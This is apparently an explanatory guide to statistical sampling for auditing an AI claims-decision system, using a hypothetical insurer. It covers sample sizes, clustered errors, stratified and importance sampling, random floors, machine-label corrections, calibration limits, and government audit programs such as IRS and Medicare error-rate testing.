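| True error rate | Passes with 0 errors allowed in 299 | Passes with 3 errors allowed in 221 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 22% | 97% |
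| 1% | 5% | 82% |
| 1.5% | 1% | 58% |
| 2% | 0.2% | 35% |
| 3% | under 0.1% | 10% |
| 4% | under 0.1% | 2% |

The 221-check plan works well for distinguishing a 0.5% error rate from a 3% one, but poorly for enforcing the 1% limit. A system with a 2% error rate, twice the limit, passes about a third of the time. The insurer may accept this if its faults tend to be large, but it shouldn't describe a pass as proof that the error rate is below 1%.

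A plan that passes a 0.5% error rate and fails a 1% rate, with the same two risks, needs about 2,480 checks, allows 18 errors, and costs roughly $99,000. *Attribute Sampling Plans* has a similar comparison for deliveries of 500 pieces. Lowering the bad rate from 15% to 8% while keeping the good rate at 5% raised the sample from 51 pieces to 226. Narrowing the gap between the two rates raises the cost, so the insurer should consider carefully which rise in errors it needs to catch.

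Borrowing a sampling plan from elsewhere is risky for the same reason. *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve*, from the statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards institute, works through a plan with 52 checks that, like the insurer's, allows three errors. If the insurer's system had the feared 3% error rate, it would still pass that plan 93% of the time.

The curve assumes accurate reviews. Under the earlier assumptions, two blind reviewers both report 81% of errors. If the insurer counts only those errors, the chance of passing a system with a 3% error rate doubles to about 20%. Raising the sample to 269 checks brings that chance back to 10%, for about $11,000 including the second reviews.

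Dodge and Romig also assumed that each delivery was uniform, and advised against mixing batches made under different conditions. A week of claims can easily break this assumption. Suppose the system decides 2,000 claims on each of five working days, and the fault starts on Thursday morning, bringing the error rate to 3% on Thursday and Friday. The error rate for the whole week is then 1.5%, and the week passes the test 58% of the time. Grouping claims by system version and policy terms helps when the insurer knows that something changed. False failures also add up over time if the test is run every week.

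After a failure, the insurer should review only the claims affected by the same fault. Full inspection made sense for a box of 1,000 telephone parts, but reviewing the rest of the week's claims would cost about $391,000.

Taking a second sample only when the first is inconclusive often requires fewer checks than taking one large sample. In one example from *Attribute Sampling Plans*, an inspector checks 88 pieces, accepts the delivery if there is at most one defect, rejects it if there are four or more, and checks another 88 if there are two or three. The delivery then passes if the two samples together have at most four defects. This plan gives almost the same protection as a single sample of 134, but averages about 106 checks when the defect rate is 1%. The drawback is that a second sample adds delay, which may matter little if reviews take a day but a lot if they take two weeks.

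### Estimating the error rate costs more

A sampling plan determines whether a system passes, but it gives only a rough estimate of the error rate. Dodge and Romig stated explicitly that they did not use the number of defects in a sample to estimate quality. If the insurer finds three errors in 221 claims, its system passes, but the best estimate of the error rate is 1.4% and rates up to about 3.5% remain plausible.

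Suppose the insurer's board asks for the error rate to within a quarter of a percentage point. The usual approximation for the number of checks, at 95% confidence, is:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / margin²

With p at 0.5%, this gives about 3,060 checks, which cost $122,000. Halving the margin quadruples the number of checks. For rare errors, precision depends mostly on how many errors turn up. Even after 3,060 checks, the insurer would have found only about 15, and the margin would still be half the error rate.

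Comparing two systems is also expensive. Kaur calculated that detecting a fall in the error rate from 1% to 0.5% with 80% probability takes about 3,679 trials of each system. To show that a new version of its system had halved the error rate, the insurer would need to spend about $294,000 on random checks. Showing that the new version does not have a 3% error rate would cost much less, and may be more urgent before a release.

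The formula above is suitable for planning but gives bad confidence intervals when errors are rare. If the insurer finds no errors in 100 checks, the Wald interval, the textbook interval based on this formula, runs from 0% to 0%. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) tested several intervals on simulated data. With fewer than 50 cases and rates near 0% or 100%, nominal 95% Wald intervals in some conditions contained the true rate no more than 60% of the time. The Wilson, Agresti–Coull and Clopper–Pearson intervals did much better, and standard statistical software offers all three.

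A sample can be too small for any method to reliably check whether a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. In *The Verification Tax*, Wang (2026) proved that if the number of labels times the error rate is below about one, no method can reliably detect a mismatch as large as the error rate itself. For the insurer's 0.5% error rate, that threshold is around 200 labels. More accurate systems need more labels for this check because each label is less likely to reveal an error.

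### When errors come in groups

All of these sample sizes are for checks drawn independently. Suppose the insurer instead picks 30 repair shops at random and checks ten claims from each, because reviewers work faster when they know a shop's paperwork. If the system misreads one shop's invoices, it will probably get most of that shop's claims wrong, so ten checks at one shop provide less information than ten checks at different shops.

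Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, the factor by which grouping increases the variance of an estimate. For groups of equal size it is approximately:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of checks per group and ρ is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in errors that lies between groups. ρ is 0 if claims from the same shop are no more alike than claims from different shops, and 1 if each shop's claims are either all right or all wrong. The effective sample size is the number of checks divided by the design effect.

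If the insurer checks ten claims per shop and ρ is a modest 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so its 300 checks are worth about 158 independent ones. If it checks 25 claims at each of 12 shops, the design effect is 3.4, and the 300 checks are worth about 88. Spreading checks over more shops is therefore usually better than checking more claims at each.

Real correlations can be far higher. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of how well language models recommend industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each maintenance rule. Models tended to get all the questions about a rule right or all wrong, so ρ was about 0.9. The design effect was about 40, which made several thousand questions equivalent to roughly 130 independent ones. For a model that scored 75%, the margin of error grew from 1.2 percentage points to 7.5.

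Finding no errors is also weaker evidence when claims are grouped. If the error rate is 1% and the insurer checks 300 independent claims, it has a 5% chance of finding no errors. If it instead checks ten claims from each of 30 shops and ρ is 0.1, the chance is about 12% under the beta-binomial, a standard model of grouped errors. Putting the effective sample size of 158 into the zero-error formula would give 20%, which is too pessimistic here. Kaur warns against this shortcut and recommends modeling the grouping directly.

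The insurer avoids the problem if it picks single claims at random from the whole week's list and draws conclusions only about that week, because the sample is then fair however the errors are grouped. The problem returns if the insurer uses the result to predict the next month, when there may be a hailstorm or a new invoice format that the sample didn't include. Unequal chances of selection also change the effective sample size.

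Asking an automatic grader the same question repeatedly is an extreme case of grouping. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had language models rate each item ten times. On one benchmark, the ten ratings were worth 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings, depending on the model and prompt. For the model with the most correlated ratings, going from ten ratings to twenty raised this figure from 1.116 to 1.123. An insurer that can afford ten grader calls should generally use them on ten different claims.

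### When one error spoils the whole output

So far the insurer has been asking what share of its claims are wrong. Sometimes an operator instead needs to know whether a single long output contains any errors. For example, an agent might write an 80-statement report on a large claim, where one false statement could change the payment. The share of statements checked then matters a great deal.

Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, examined this problem. They considered an output with n statements, of which f are false, and a reviewer who checks b at random and passes the output if all b are true. The chance that a faulty output passes is:

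q = C(n − f, b) / C(n, b)

They then used Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that an output that passed has no errors, which they called the predictive value of a pass. If p is the probability before the check that the output has no errors, this value is p / (p + (1 − p) × q).

To test the formula, they assembled artificial documents of 10, 20, 40 or 80 statements from FEVEROUS and FEVER, two public collections of factual claims with known labels. Half of the documents, in effect, had no errors, and the others had one, two or five statements that were false or lacked support. For each combination of settings they built 1,000 documents of each kind and simulated 20 audits of every document, checking three, five or ten statements. The results for five checks and two bad statements in FEVEROUS were:

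| Statements in the document | Faulty documents that pass | Passed documents with no errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 82% |
| 80 | 88% | 53% |

Before any checking, the probability that a document had no errors was 50%. Finding no errors in five checks of an 80-statement document raised it only to 53%. The share of all documents that passed rose from 61% to 94% as documents grew longer, so a manager watching the pass rate would have thought quality was improving.

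More checks helped, but when five of 80 statements were bad, ten checks still missed 50% of faulty documents, compared with 82% for three checks. When two statements are bad, a reviewer has to check five of 10 statements, or 40 of 80, to make a pass at least 80% reliable. For 90% reliability, the reviewer has to check seven of 10 or 53 of 80. Bańka and Chudziak suggest either doing more checks on longer outputs or limiting output length.

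These results are consistent with the rule that the number of checks matters more than the percentage checked. Two bad statements are 20% of a 10-statement document but only 2.5% of an 80-statement one, and five checks are unlikely to detect a 2.5% error rate in a pool of any size. When the share of bad statements was instead held at 20%, the predictive value of a pass fell only from 82% to 76%.

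The simulation mainly confirms the formula, since the audits were random and the labels were assumed to be perfect. It doesn't show how many errors real AI reports contain or whether those errors cluster. The result also depends on the 50% starting point. If 90% of an agent's 80-statement reports had no errors, five clean checks on one report would raise the chance that it was error-free only from 90% to 91%. The insurer would learn almost nothing about that report, but checks pooled across many reports could still measure how often the agent's statements are wrong.

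## Choosing which decisions to check

In all of these samples, every claim had the same chance of selection. The insurer can often learn more for the same money by checking some claims more often than others, provided it knows each claim's chance and adjusts for it. Suppose its system attaches a confidence score to each decision, and the insurer sorts the claims into two groups:

| Group | Claims a week | Ordinary error rate | Wrong decisions a week |
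|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful | 1,000 | 4% | 40 |
| Confident | 9,000 | 0.11% | about 10 |

Spending all 100 weekly checks on the doubtful claims would find about four errors a week, compared with one every two weeks if the checks were spread at random. But the insurer would then have no current information about the other 90% of its decisions.

### Splitting the checks between groups

In stratified sampling, the insurer divides the claims into groups, called strata, and draws a separate random sample from each. It then combines the results according to the size of the groups:

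error rate = 0.1 × rate among doubtful claims + 0.9 × rate among confident claims

In 1934, the statistician Jerzy Neyman worked out how to split a fixed number of checks among groups to get the most precise estimate. *TS-Neyman* (Morikawa, Pervin and Kim, 2026) explains that each group's share should be proportional to N × S, where N is the number of cases in the group and S is the standard deviation of the outcome within it. For a group with error rate p, S is √(p × (1 − p)), which is close to √p when errors are rare.

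Confident claims still get most of the checks because the best checking rate is roughly proportional to the square root of the error rate. Their error rate is about 36 times lower than that of doubtful claims, so they should be checked at about a sixth of the rate. But there are nine times as many of them, so the best split is 60% confident and 40% doubtful.

To estimate the overall error rate to within a quarter of a percentage point, the insurer would need about this many checks:

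| Split | Checks | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| All claims at random, ignoring the groups | 3,060 | $122,000 |
| 10% doubtful, 90% confident | 2,970 | $119,000 |
| 40% doubtful, 60% confident | 1,500 | $60,000 |
| 50% doubtful, 50% confident | 1,570 | $63,000 |
| 90% doubtful, 10% confident | 5,730 | $229,000 |

The best split halves the cost. An even split is nearly as good, so the insurer doesn't need exact shares. Sampling each group in proportion to its size, the default, saves only 3% here. Concentrating heavily on the doubtful claims is much worse than ignoring the groups.

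The 1,500 figure is somewhat optimistic. About 900 of those checks go to confident claims and find only one error on average, which is too few for the usual margin of error to be reliable.

When checks differ in cost, Morikawa and colleagues divide each group's share by the square root of its cost per check. If a doubtful claim costs $90 to review and a confident one costs $40, the doubtful claims' share of the checks falls from 40% to about 30%.

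### Weighting the results

Say the insurer checks 40 of 1,000 doubtful claims and 60 of 9,000 confident ones in a week. Each checked doubtful claim then represents 25 claims, and each checked confident claim represents 150. These multipliers are called inverse-probability weights because each is one divided by the claim's chance of selection. They keep the estimate unbiased because a claim with a one-in-150 chance of selection counts 150 times when it is selected, so it counts once on average.

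If reviewers find two wrong decisions among the doubtful claims and none among the confident ones, the estimate is 2 × 25 = 50 wrong decisions in 10,000, or 0.5%. Simply dividing two errors by 100 checks would give 2% instead.

The weights also magnify reviewers' mistakes. One reported error among the confident claims adds 1.5 percentage points to the week's estimate, so having a second blind reviewer confirm each error is especially important for those claims.

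### When the insurer doesn't know the error rates

Neyman's formula uses each group's error rate, which is what the insurer is trying to find out. Estimating those rates from a small pilot can lead the insurer to badly misallocate checks when errors are rare. A pilot of 50 confident claims has a 95% chance of finding no errors. The estimated standard deviation is then zero, so the formula assigns no further checks to confident claims, which make up 90% of the total.

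Morikawa and colleagues simulated five groups with error rates from 2% to 35%. When they split the labels according to a small pilot, the mean squared error (the average squared distance from the true rate) was 4 to 38 times that of the ideal split. When they gave every group the same number of labels, it was only 36% to 49% higher than with the ideal split.

Their own method, TS-Neyman, keeps a range of plausible variances for each group. Before each check, it draws a random value from each range and picks the group where another label would help most if those values were true. Groups with few labels have wide ranges, so they keep getting some checks. The method stayed within about 15% of the ideal in that simulation. However, it assumes each label arrives before the next choice, which is unrealistic if reviews take days. Morikawa and colleagues also recommend a minimum quota for every group.

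A simpler precaution is to assume a higher error rate for the confident claims than the insurer expects. If the insurer assumes 0.3% and the true rate is 0.11%, it puts 72% of its checks on confident claims and needs only about 6% more labels than it would with the ideal split. Assuming a rate that is far too low adds many more labels than that.

The system's own scores are a risky substitute for past labels. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, took 19 question-answering systems whose answers people had already graded, hid the grades, and revealed 250 per system. When they used automatic scores to set how many labels each group got, the mean squared error fell for 13 systems, by up to 49.5%, and rose for the other six, by up to 71.7%. In the worst case, the top group's scores were almost perfect, so its quota fell from 25 labels to five, but people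 had accepted only 77% of its answers. Making the scores artificially more confident increased the error in 26 of 27 tests.

Liu and colleagues suggest starting with groups based on scores and sampling each group in proportion to its size. This is safe, but grouping alone helped them more than it helps the insurer, because their outcomes were much more evenly divided. The insurer's saving comes almost entirely from sampling groups out of proportion to their size, which can go wrong.

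### The random floor

Now suppose the missed change in policy terms affects only the confident claims. Their error rate rises from 0.11% to 2.9%, while the doubtful claims stay at 4%. This brings the overall rate to 3%, the rate the insurer fears.

A team that checks only doubtful claims finds about four errors a week both before and after the fault. It will therefore learn of the fault only when outcomes arrive, even if it checks a larger number of doubtful claims.

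An error is more informative if you know which group it came from. With the 40/60 split, the 60 confident claims include at least one error in 83% of faulty weeks and 6% of ordinary ones. A random sample of 100 claims includes at least one error in 39% of ordinary weeks, so finding one there is weaker evidence of a fault.

During the fault, the split that was best beforehand gives an estimate of the error rate whose variance is about a third higher than with simple random sampling. The insurer should therefore work out a new split once it knows that something has changed.

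Every decision needs some minimum chance of selection, however safe it looks, to guard against this kind of fault. This minimum is called the random floor. If a group has zero chance of selection, weighting can't correct for its absence, because its weight would be one divided by zero, and the estimate leaves out that group's errors.

The insurer can derive the size of the floor from the number of wrong decisions it would accept before noticing a fault. Call the floor f and the number of wrong decisions k. The chance that the insurer checks none of them is:

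P(miss all) = (1 − f)ᵏ

To keep the chance of missing all k wrong confident decisions at 5% or less, the fraction of confident claims checked, f, must be at least about 3/k, by the rule of three. The fault produces 261 such errors a week. To have a 95% chance of checking at least one in the first week, the insurer needs a floor of about 1.1%, or 103 confident claims a week, at a weekly cost of about $4,100. If it can wait four weeks, checking 26 a week is enough, at about $1,000 a week, but by then the fault will have cost about $500,000.

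The calculation doesn't depend on where the errors are. They could all involve one repair shop or one obscure exclusion, and the insurer wouldn't have to guess which. This is the main advantage of a floor over any targeted search. The floor requires a random draw, made after the system has decided, and a record of each claim's chance of being selected in that draw. One error caught this way is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove the system has a fault.

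### Giving every claim its own chance

Importance sampling takes the idea of unequal chances further by giving each claim its own. The insurer estimates how likely each decision is to be wrong, checks the riskier ones more often, and weights the results as before:

error rate = (1 / N) × Σ (1 / πᵢ), summed over the checked decisions that were wrong

Here N is the number of decisions and πᵢ is the chance of selection for decision i. Statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator.

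The best way to estimate the error rate is to make each claim's chance of being checked proportional to the square root of its risk of being wrong, so a claim that is four times as likely to be wrong should be twice as likely to be checked. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026) presents this kind of rule as a version of Neyman allocation for individual cases.

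The danger is a claim that looks safe but is wrong. Suppose the insurer gives such a claim a 0.1% chance of selection. The error goes unnoticed in nearly every week, and when the claim is selected, its weight of 1,000 adds ten percentage points to the estimate. The estimate is still right on average, but a single week's figure is not much use. A floor of 0.5% on the chance of selection limits the weight to 200 and the increase to two points.

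Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, found this problem in survey data on presidential approval. They trained a model on a small dataset, so it judged its own uncertainty poorly. Asking the people it was least sure about gave a less precise estimate than asking people at random. Their remedy is to mix the two:

chance of selection = (1 − ρ) × targeted chance + ρ × uniform chance

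With ρ at 0 the sample is fully targeted, with ρ at 1 it is purely random, and any value above 0 creates a random floor. Li and colleagues choose ρ from an estimate of how large the model's errors are, and allow for that estimate being wrong. In their survey example the mixture beat both extremes. They prove that, for large samples and an accurately estimated ρ, the best mixture is never worse than either extreme. *Active Statistical Inference* (2024) had already recommended some uniform sampling for the same reason, with a fixed share if the operator has no past data.

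### Amazon's comparison

Amazon researchers Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) tested a combination of stratified and importance sampling in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*. They allocate checks to each group in proportion to its size and give riskier cases within the group a higher chance of selection. They reject Neyman allocation as generally infeasible for monitoring because estimating each group's variance takes many labels. That objection is fair for a new system, but less so for one that has been audited for a year.

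Simulated audits on six datasets measured the method's relative efficiency, which is the mean squared error of simple random sampling divided by that of the method. A value of 2 means that simple random sampling would need about twice as many labels to be as accurate.

| Dataset | Error rate | Labels | Stratified | Importance | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.99% | 100 | 0.95 | 7.84 | 8.97 |
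| MNIST | 0.99% | 1,400 | 0.99 | 7.82 | 9.27 |
| Breast cancer | 2.46% | 50 | 1.24 | 0.92 | 1.65 |
| CIFAR10 (photographs) | 18.83% | 200 | 1.01 | 1.12 | 1.66 |
| CIFAR10 | 18.83% | 750 | 1.21 | 1.62 | 1.59 |
| Digits (pen strokes) | 3.78% | 40 | – | 2.28 | 2.52 |
| Digits | 3.78% | 80 | – | 3.44 | 2.20 |
| Credit default | 18.88% | 500 | 1.11 | 1.02 | 1.42 |
| Company data | 0.44% | 500 | 2.57 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
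| Company data | 0.44% | 2,500 | 2.43 | 4.86 | 4.53 |

The company data, which cover 342,035 cases from a deployed system with an error rate of 0.44%, are closest to the insurer's situation. On these data, 500 labels used with the combined method were as useful as about 3,160 labels from randomly chosen cases.

The combination lost to plain importance sampling three times. Two of those differences, on CIFAR10 and the company data, are well within the margin of error. The loss on Digits looks real, but the paper's appendix lists importance sampling's efficiency at the same number of labels as 1.65, not 3.44, so the size of the loss is unclear. On MNIST, the combination also lost to an adaptive form of importance sampling that updated its choices as labels came in. That method's efficiency was 10.31 with 100 labels and 12.82 with 1,400. An adaptive version of stratified sampling, from *FILA*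 (2022), did little better than random sampling on MNIST, with efficiencies of 1.02 and 1.07.

These figures probably overstate how well all the methods work. They come from combinations of groups and scores selected from a larger set of tests, whereas an operator has to choose a combination before seeing any labels. The datasets also had a fixed error pattern, so the study doesn't show how well the methods would detect a new fault among cases that used to be safe. Importance sampling alone can also do worse than choosing at random, as it did by a small margin in the breast cancer result.

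### Checking in proportion to money

An error rate counts a $50 mistake the same as a $50,000 mistake. Financial auditors who care about the total amount misstated often use monetary unit sampling, which selects dollars instead of claims. They list the claims with their amounts, pick a random starting dollar, and select dollars at a fixed interval from there. They then check each claim that contains a selected dollar.

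Suppose a week's claims total $20 million, and the insurer can afford 100 checks. The interval is $200,000. A $1,000 claim has a 0.5% chance of selection, a $50,000 claim has a 25% chance, and the insurer always checks claims of $200,000 or more.

Each error is projected onto its interval according to the share of the payment that was wrong. If the insurer paid $5,000 on a claim worth $4,000, 20% of the payment was wrong, so the projected error is 20% of the $200,000 interval, or $40,000. If all 100 checks are clean, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that no more than about 3% of the money, or $600,000, was paid in error. This assumes that no error exceeds the full amount of its claim.

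Like sampling from the payments file, sampling by the amount paid gives wrongly refused claims no chance of selection. Sampling by the amount claimed fixes this but still rarely selects small claims, although a wrongly refused $400 claim may matter a great deal to the person who made it.

Monetary sampling is also a poor way to estimate the share of decisions that are wrong. A $100 claim has a 0.05% chance of selection, so one error in such a claim would have a weight of 2,000 and add 20 percentage points to the estimated error rate. If the insurer instead selects half its checks by dollar amount and half at random, the weight falls to about 190. Tax and benefit agencies have to make a similar compromise because they look for large losses but also publish error rates.

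### Searching for unknown unknowns

Random checks find confident errors slowly, so researchers have looked for faster methods. They call these errors "unknown unknowns", and call errors the system made with low confidence "known unknowns". In 2015, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost asked people to search for a model's confident errors in a game-like setting, and found that the errors followed patterns.

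*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) presents an algorithm for choosing which cases to check. In one of its examples, an image classifier trained only on black dogs and on cats that weren't black had learned to tell them apart by color, so it confidently labeled white dogs as cats. Checking the cases where the classifier was unsure would not have revealed this error.

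Their method first groups confident cases that have similar features and similar scores. It checks one case from each group, then favors groups where it has found errors while still returning to groups it has rarely checked. On the image data, it did better than both random selection and checking the least confident cases first. *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data* (2024) describes a later method that again uses people. Crowdworkers see simple rules that approximate a model's confident decisions and look for cases that contradict them.

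The approach depends on errors being clustered and on the available data distinguishing the clusters. Lakkaraju and colleagues created their blind spots deliberately, for instance by removing whole groups from the training data, so clustering was likely. They also checked 20% of the confident cases in the class they examined. For the insurer, checking 20% of the confident claims would mean 1,800 checks a week, at a cost of $72,000.

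The insurer can apply this idea more cheaply by starting from an error found in its random checks. If the system misread one shop's invoice, the insurer can check that shop's other claims, and then other claims with the same invoice format. It should leave these follow-up checks out of the estimated error rate, because it chose those claims for their higher chance of error.

### Correcting machine-made labels with a few real ones

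Prediction-powered inference uses a small random sample of real labels to correct the average of many machine-made ones, such as an automatic grader's. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give this formula for an average:

estimate = machine average over all cases − average of (machine label − real label) over the checked cases

Angelopoulos and colleagues call the second term the rectifier. For averages, the method is what survey statisticians call the difference estimator, but Angelopoulos and colleagues extended it to many other quantities.

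Suppose the insurer's grader catches 80% of wrong decisions and wrongly faults 1% of correct ones. It flags 140 of the week's 10,000 claims, or 1.4%. People also review a random sample of 1,000 claims. The grader flags 14 of these, while the reviewers find five wrong decisions in the whole sample. The grader's estimate of the error rate is therefore 0.9 percentage points too high, and subtracting this from 1.4% gives a corrected estimate of 0.5%.

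Unlike the Rogan–Gladen correction, this doesn't require the insurer to know the grader's catch rate or assume that it stays constant. If neither the system nor the grader has the new policy terms, the grader will miss the new errors, but some of them will turn up in the random sample and raise the estimate. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) instead estimates the grader's two error rates from a small labeled set, which shows more clearly whether the grader is any good.

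The correction removes bias, but it doesn't always save labels. The margin of error depends mostly on how much the difference between machine and real labels varies:

95% margin = 1.96 × √(variance of (machine − real) / n + variance of machine / N)

Here n is the number of real labels and N is the number of machine labels. In the insurer's example the margin is about 0.7 percentage points, compared with 0.4 from the 1,000 real labels alone. The grader widened the margin because it is wrong on about 1.1% of claims, twice as often as the system it is grading. When errors are rare, a grader that is right 99% of the time can still be too inaccurate to help.

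*PPI++* (2023) fixes this by choosing how much weight to give the machine labels. The insurer's grader would get a weight of roughly 0.3 and reduce the number of real labels needed by just over a fifth. If the grader wrongly faulted 0.1% of correct decisions instead of 1%, the reduction would be about 60%. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for how many real labels to plan for, which produce the ordinary sample size if the machine labels carry no information.

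The insurer also mustn't tune the grader on the labels it uses for the correction. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that the method is valid only if the predictions are independent of those labels. A grader adjusted to agree with the reviewers on the 1,000 claims reviewed this week would look more accurate on those claims than it is on the other 9,000.

Grouping cases by score leaves little for a correction based on the same scores to add. Liu and colleagues found that after they divided cases into ten groups by score, even the best possible linear correction reduced the mean squared error by only 1% to 5%. Without the groups, the corrections they tested reduced it by about 4% to 38%. An insurer that already samples by confidence can therefore expect less from a correction based on the same confidence scores. A grader that uses different evidence could still help.

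### Why confidence scores can't certify themselves

Many of these methods use confidence scores to choose which decisions to check, but reliably verifying those scores also requires labels. A system is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Wang proved in *The Verification Tax* that no method can guarantee an accurate measurement of calibration without real labels.

The proof compares two possible worlds. Say the system reports 99% confidence on a set of claims. It is right on 99% of them in one world and 60% in the other. The claims, decisions and scores are identical in both, so any method that uses only those must give the same estimate of the gap between confidence and accuracy. The true gap is zero in the first world and 39 percentage points in the second, so the estimate is wrong by at least 19.5 points in one of them.

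Wang shows that, in general, the worst-case error can be at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, however many unlabeled cases there are. The result applies to asking a system to assess itself, comparing its repeated answers, and using another language model as a judge without access to correct answers. Access to the system's internals helps only if it greatly narrows down how the scores could be wrong.

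This worst-case result rules out a guarantee, but a label-free signal can still be useful most of the time. In Wang's tests on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, more confident answers were more often right for all three models. Confidence was a much less reliable guide to how far the scores themselves were off. This second relationship was not statistically significant in 80% of the paper's tests according to the abstract, or 89% according to the main text. Some of those tests seem to have compared only a few bands of confidence, so they could easily have missed a real relationship.

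The theorem is also about calibration, which is different from the error rate. If the insurer's system assigns 99.5% confidence to every claim and is wrong on 0.5% of them, it is perfectly calibrated. If it assigns 90% instead, its calibration is off by 9.5 points, but its error rate is the same. An insurer that only wants the error rate can estimate it from random checks and ignore the scores. Calibration matters when the insurer uses the scores as probabilities, for example to set each claim's chance of being checked.

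Calibration also takes more labels to measure than accuracy. Wang calculates that with MMLU's 14,042 questions, the smallest difference an evaluator can detect is about 0.6 percentage points in accuracy and 2.8 points in calibration error. Choosing which confidence levels to label as results come in, instead of labeling at random, reduces the number of labels needed. Under Wang's assumptions, halving the error in a calibration estimate takes about eight times as many labels with random selection, but only four times as many with this method.

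## What tax, benefit and payment auditors do

US government agencies have paid for labels on large numbers of decisions for decades. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), Medicare and the unemployment insurance system use random audits to measure errors. The IRS and Medicare run separate, targeted audits to recover money.

### Random audits of tax returns

For its National Research Program, the IRS draws a stratified random sample of individual tax returns, and examiners check each one almost line by line. Ordinary audits are narrower and concentrate on returns with high risk scores. GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024), a report by Congress's audit agency, gives the approximate size of the random sample:

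| Tax year | Returns sampled |
|---|---|
| 2001 | 45,000 |
| 2006–2015 | 12,500 to 14,200 a year |
| 2016 | 3,400 |
| 2017 and 2018 | 4,000 a year |
| 2019 | 8,000, half of them chosen by a new method |
| 2020 | 1,500 |
| 2021 | 4,000 |

The IRS uses the results to estimate the tax gap, the difference between the tax people and companies owe and what they pay voluntarily and on time. It also uses them to estimate improper payments of tax credits and to update the models that pick returns for ordinary audits. Johnson's *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* gives the latest tax gap figure as $696 billion for 2022. That means taxpayers paid on time about 85% of what they owed.

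The 2022 figure still relies on audits of returns from 2014 to 2016. GAO notes that such projections generally assume compliance has stayed the same, so they can't show whether it has changed. This matters now because the IRS has lost about 36% of its examination and collection staff. CFO Brew's *IRS audit revenue fell 35 percent in FY 2025* reports that audits brought in $6.5 billion that year, down from $10.0 billion. The lower revenue reflects less auditing, and finding out whether taxpayers have also become less honest would require recent random audits. The IRS was due to update its estimates in fall 2025, but in September 2026 GAO's *Tax Fraud* (2026) still used 2022 as the latest year with an estimate of total tax owed.

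Examiners also miss a lot, even when they check returns line by line. The IRS corrects for this statistically, which raises its estimate of underreported individual income tax from $145 billion to $278 billion a year. In effect, it assumes that examiners find only about half of the underreporting. GAO criticized the IRS for not analyzing the causes of the half they miss.

Cutting the sample saved money but made the results less detailed. The sample used to include more than 2,500 returns claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-income workers, and now includes fewer than 500. All else equal, that more than doubles the margin of error for the credit.

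### Medicare's yearly error rate

The Comprehensive Error Rate Testing program (CERT) covers traditional Medicare, which pays doctors and hospitals for each service. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, reports in its *2025 Medicare Fee-for-Service Supplemental Improper Payment Data* (2025) that CERT sampled 49,061 claims and reviewed 37,651 of them. CMS estimates that $28.8 billion of the $439.9 billion spent, or 6.55%, was paid improperly, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.9% to 7.2%.

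This rate depends heavily on what counts as an error. Missing or insufficient paperwork accounts for 65% of the improper payments. If CMS reported those payments separately, as the insurer does with claims its reviewers can't settle, the rate would be about 2.3%. CMS's *Fiscal Year 2025 Improper Payments Fact Sheet* (2026) stresses that the rate does not measure fraud. CERT may also count some fraudulent payments as correct, because a fraudulent claim can have perfect paperwork.

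CERT needs a large sample mainly because CMS wants separate improper payment rates for contractors and types of service, as well as a national rate. From 1996 to 2002, the health department's inspector general estimated the national rate from about 6,000 claims a year, too few to give these separate rates. CMS enlarged the sample when it took over in 2003. Medical equipment and supplies now make up 23% of its reviews. They account for only 2% of payments but have an improper payment rate of 24.1%. Some groups are still too small to measure reliably. In Wyoming, 76 reviewed claims gave a rate of 18.5%, with an interval from −7.0% to 44.1%.

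These labels cost far more than the insurer's $40. ExecutiveBiz's *Serco Inc. to Support CERT Program Under $109M CMS Contract* describes a seven-year contract for reviewing the sample, or about $16 million a year and a little over $300 per sampled claim. Somebody also has to request and receive the medical records. Adams (2016), in *NCI Lands $87M Recompete Award for CMS Error Rate Testing Program Support*, reported an earlier contract that included this work and was worth up to $87 million over five years. The review contract still costs only about 0.05% of the improper payments it helps to measure.

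CMS uses the findings to identify the causes of errors, such as missing physicians' orders at nursing facilities, and to plan corrections. But the program is far too slow to give early warning, since the rate for fiscal 2025 covers claims that providers submitted between July 2023 and June 2024.

### Checking refusals as well as payments

Benefit Accuracy Measurement covers unemployment insurance, which the states run under federal oversight. State agencies draw random samples of paid claims and investigate whether each decision was right. According to the Department of Labor's *Supporting Statement Part B*, they also sample refusals every week from three separate lists: "monetary" refusals (usually for too little past earnings), "separation" refusals (over how the job ended) and "nonseparation" refusals (for other reasons, such as not being available for work).

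*Improper payments rose to $183B in 2025* (Miller, 2026) puts the improper payment rate for fiscal 2025 at 14.9%, or about $5.6 billion. The Department of Labor also calculates a separate improper denial rate, which its guidance defines as the weighted share of denied claims for which the investigation found that the claimant should have been eligible or was owed more. The two rates can't be added directly because the first is a share of money and the second is a share of claims.

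The federal government uses the results to report improper payments and to find and fix weaknesses in the state systems. *Workers Denied* (2025), a guide from the National Employment Law Project, a workers' advocacy group, explains how outsiders can use the denial audits to judge how serious a state's wrongful denials are, find where in the process they arise, and examine what the agency has done about them.

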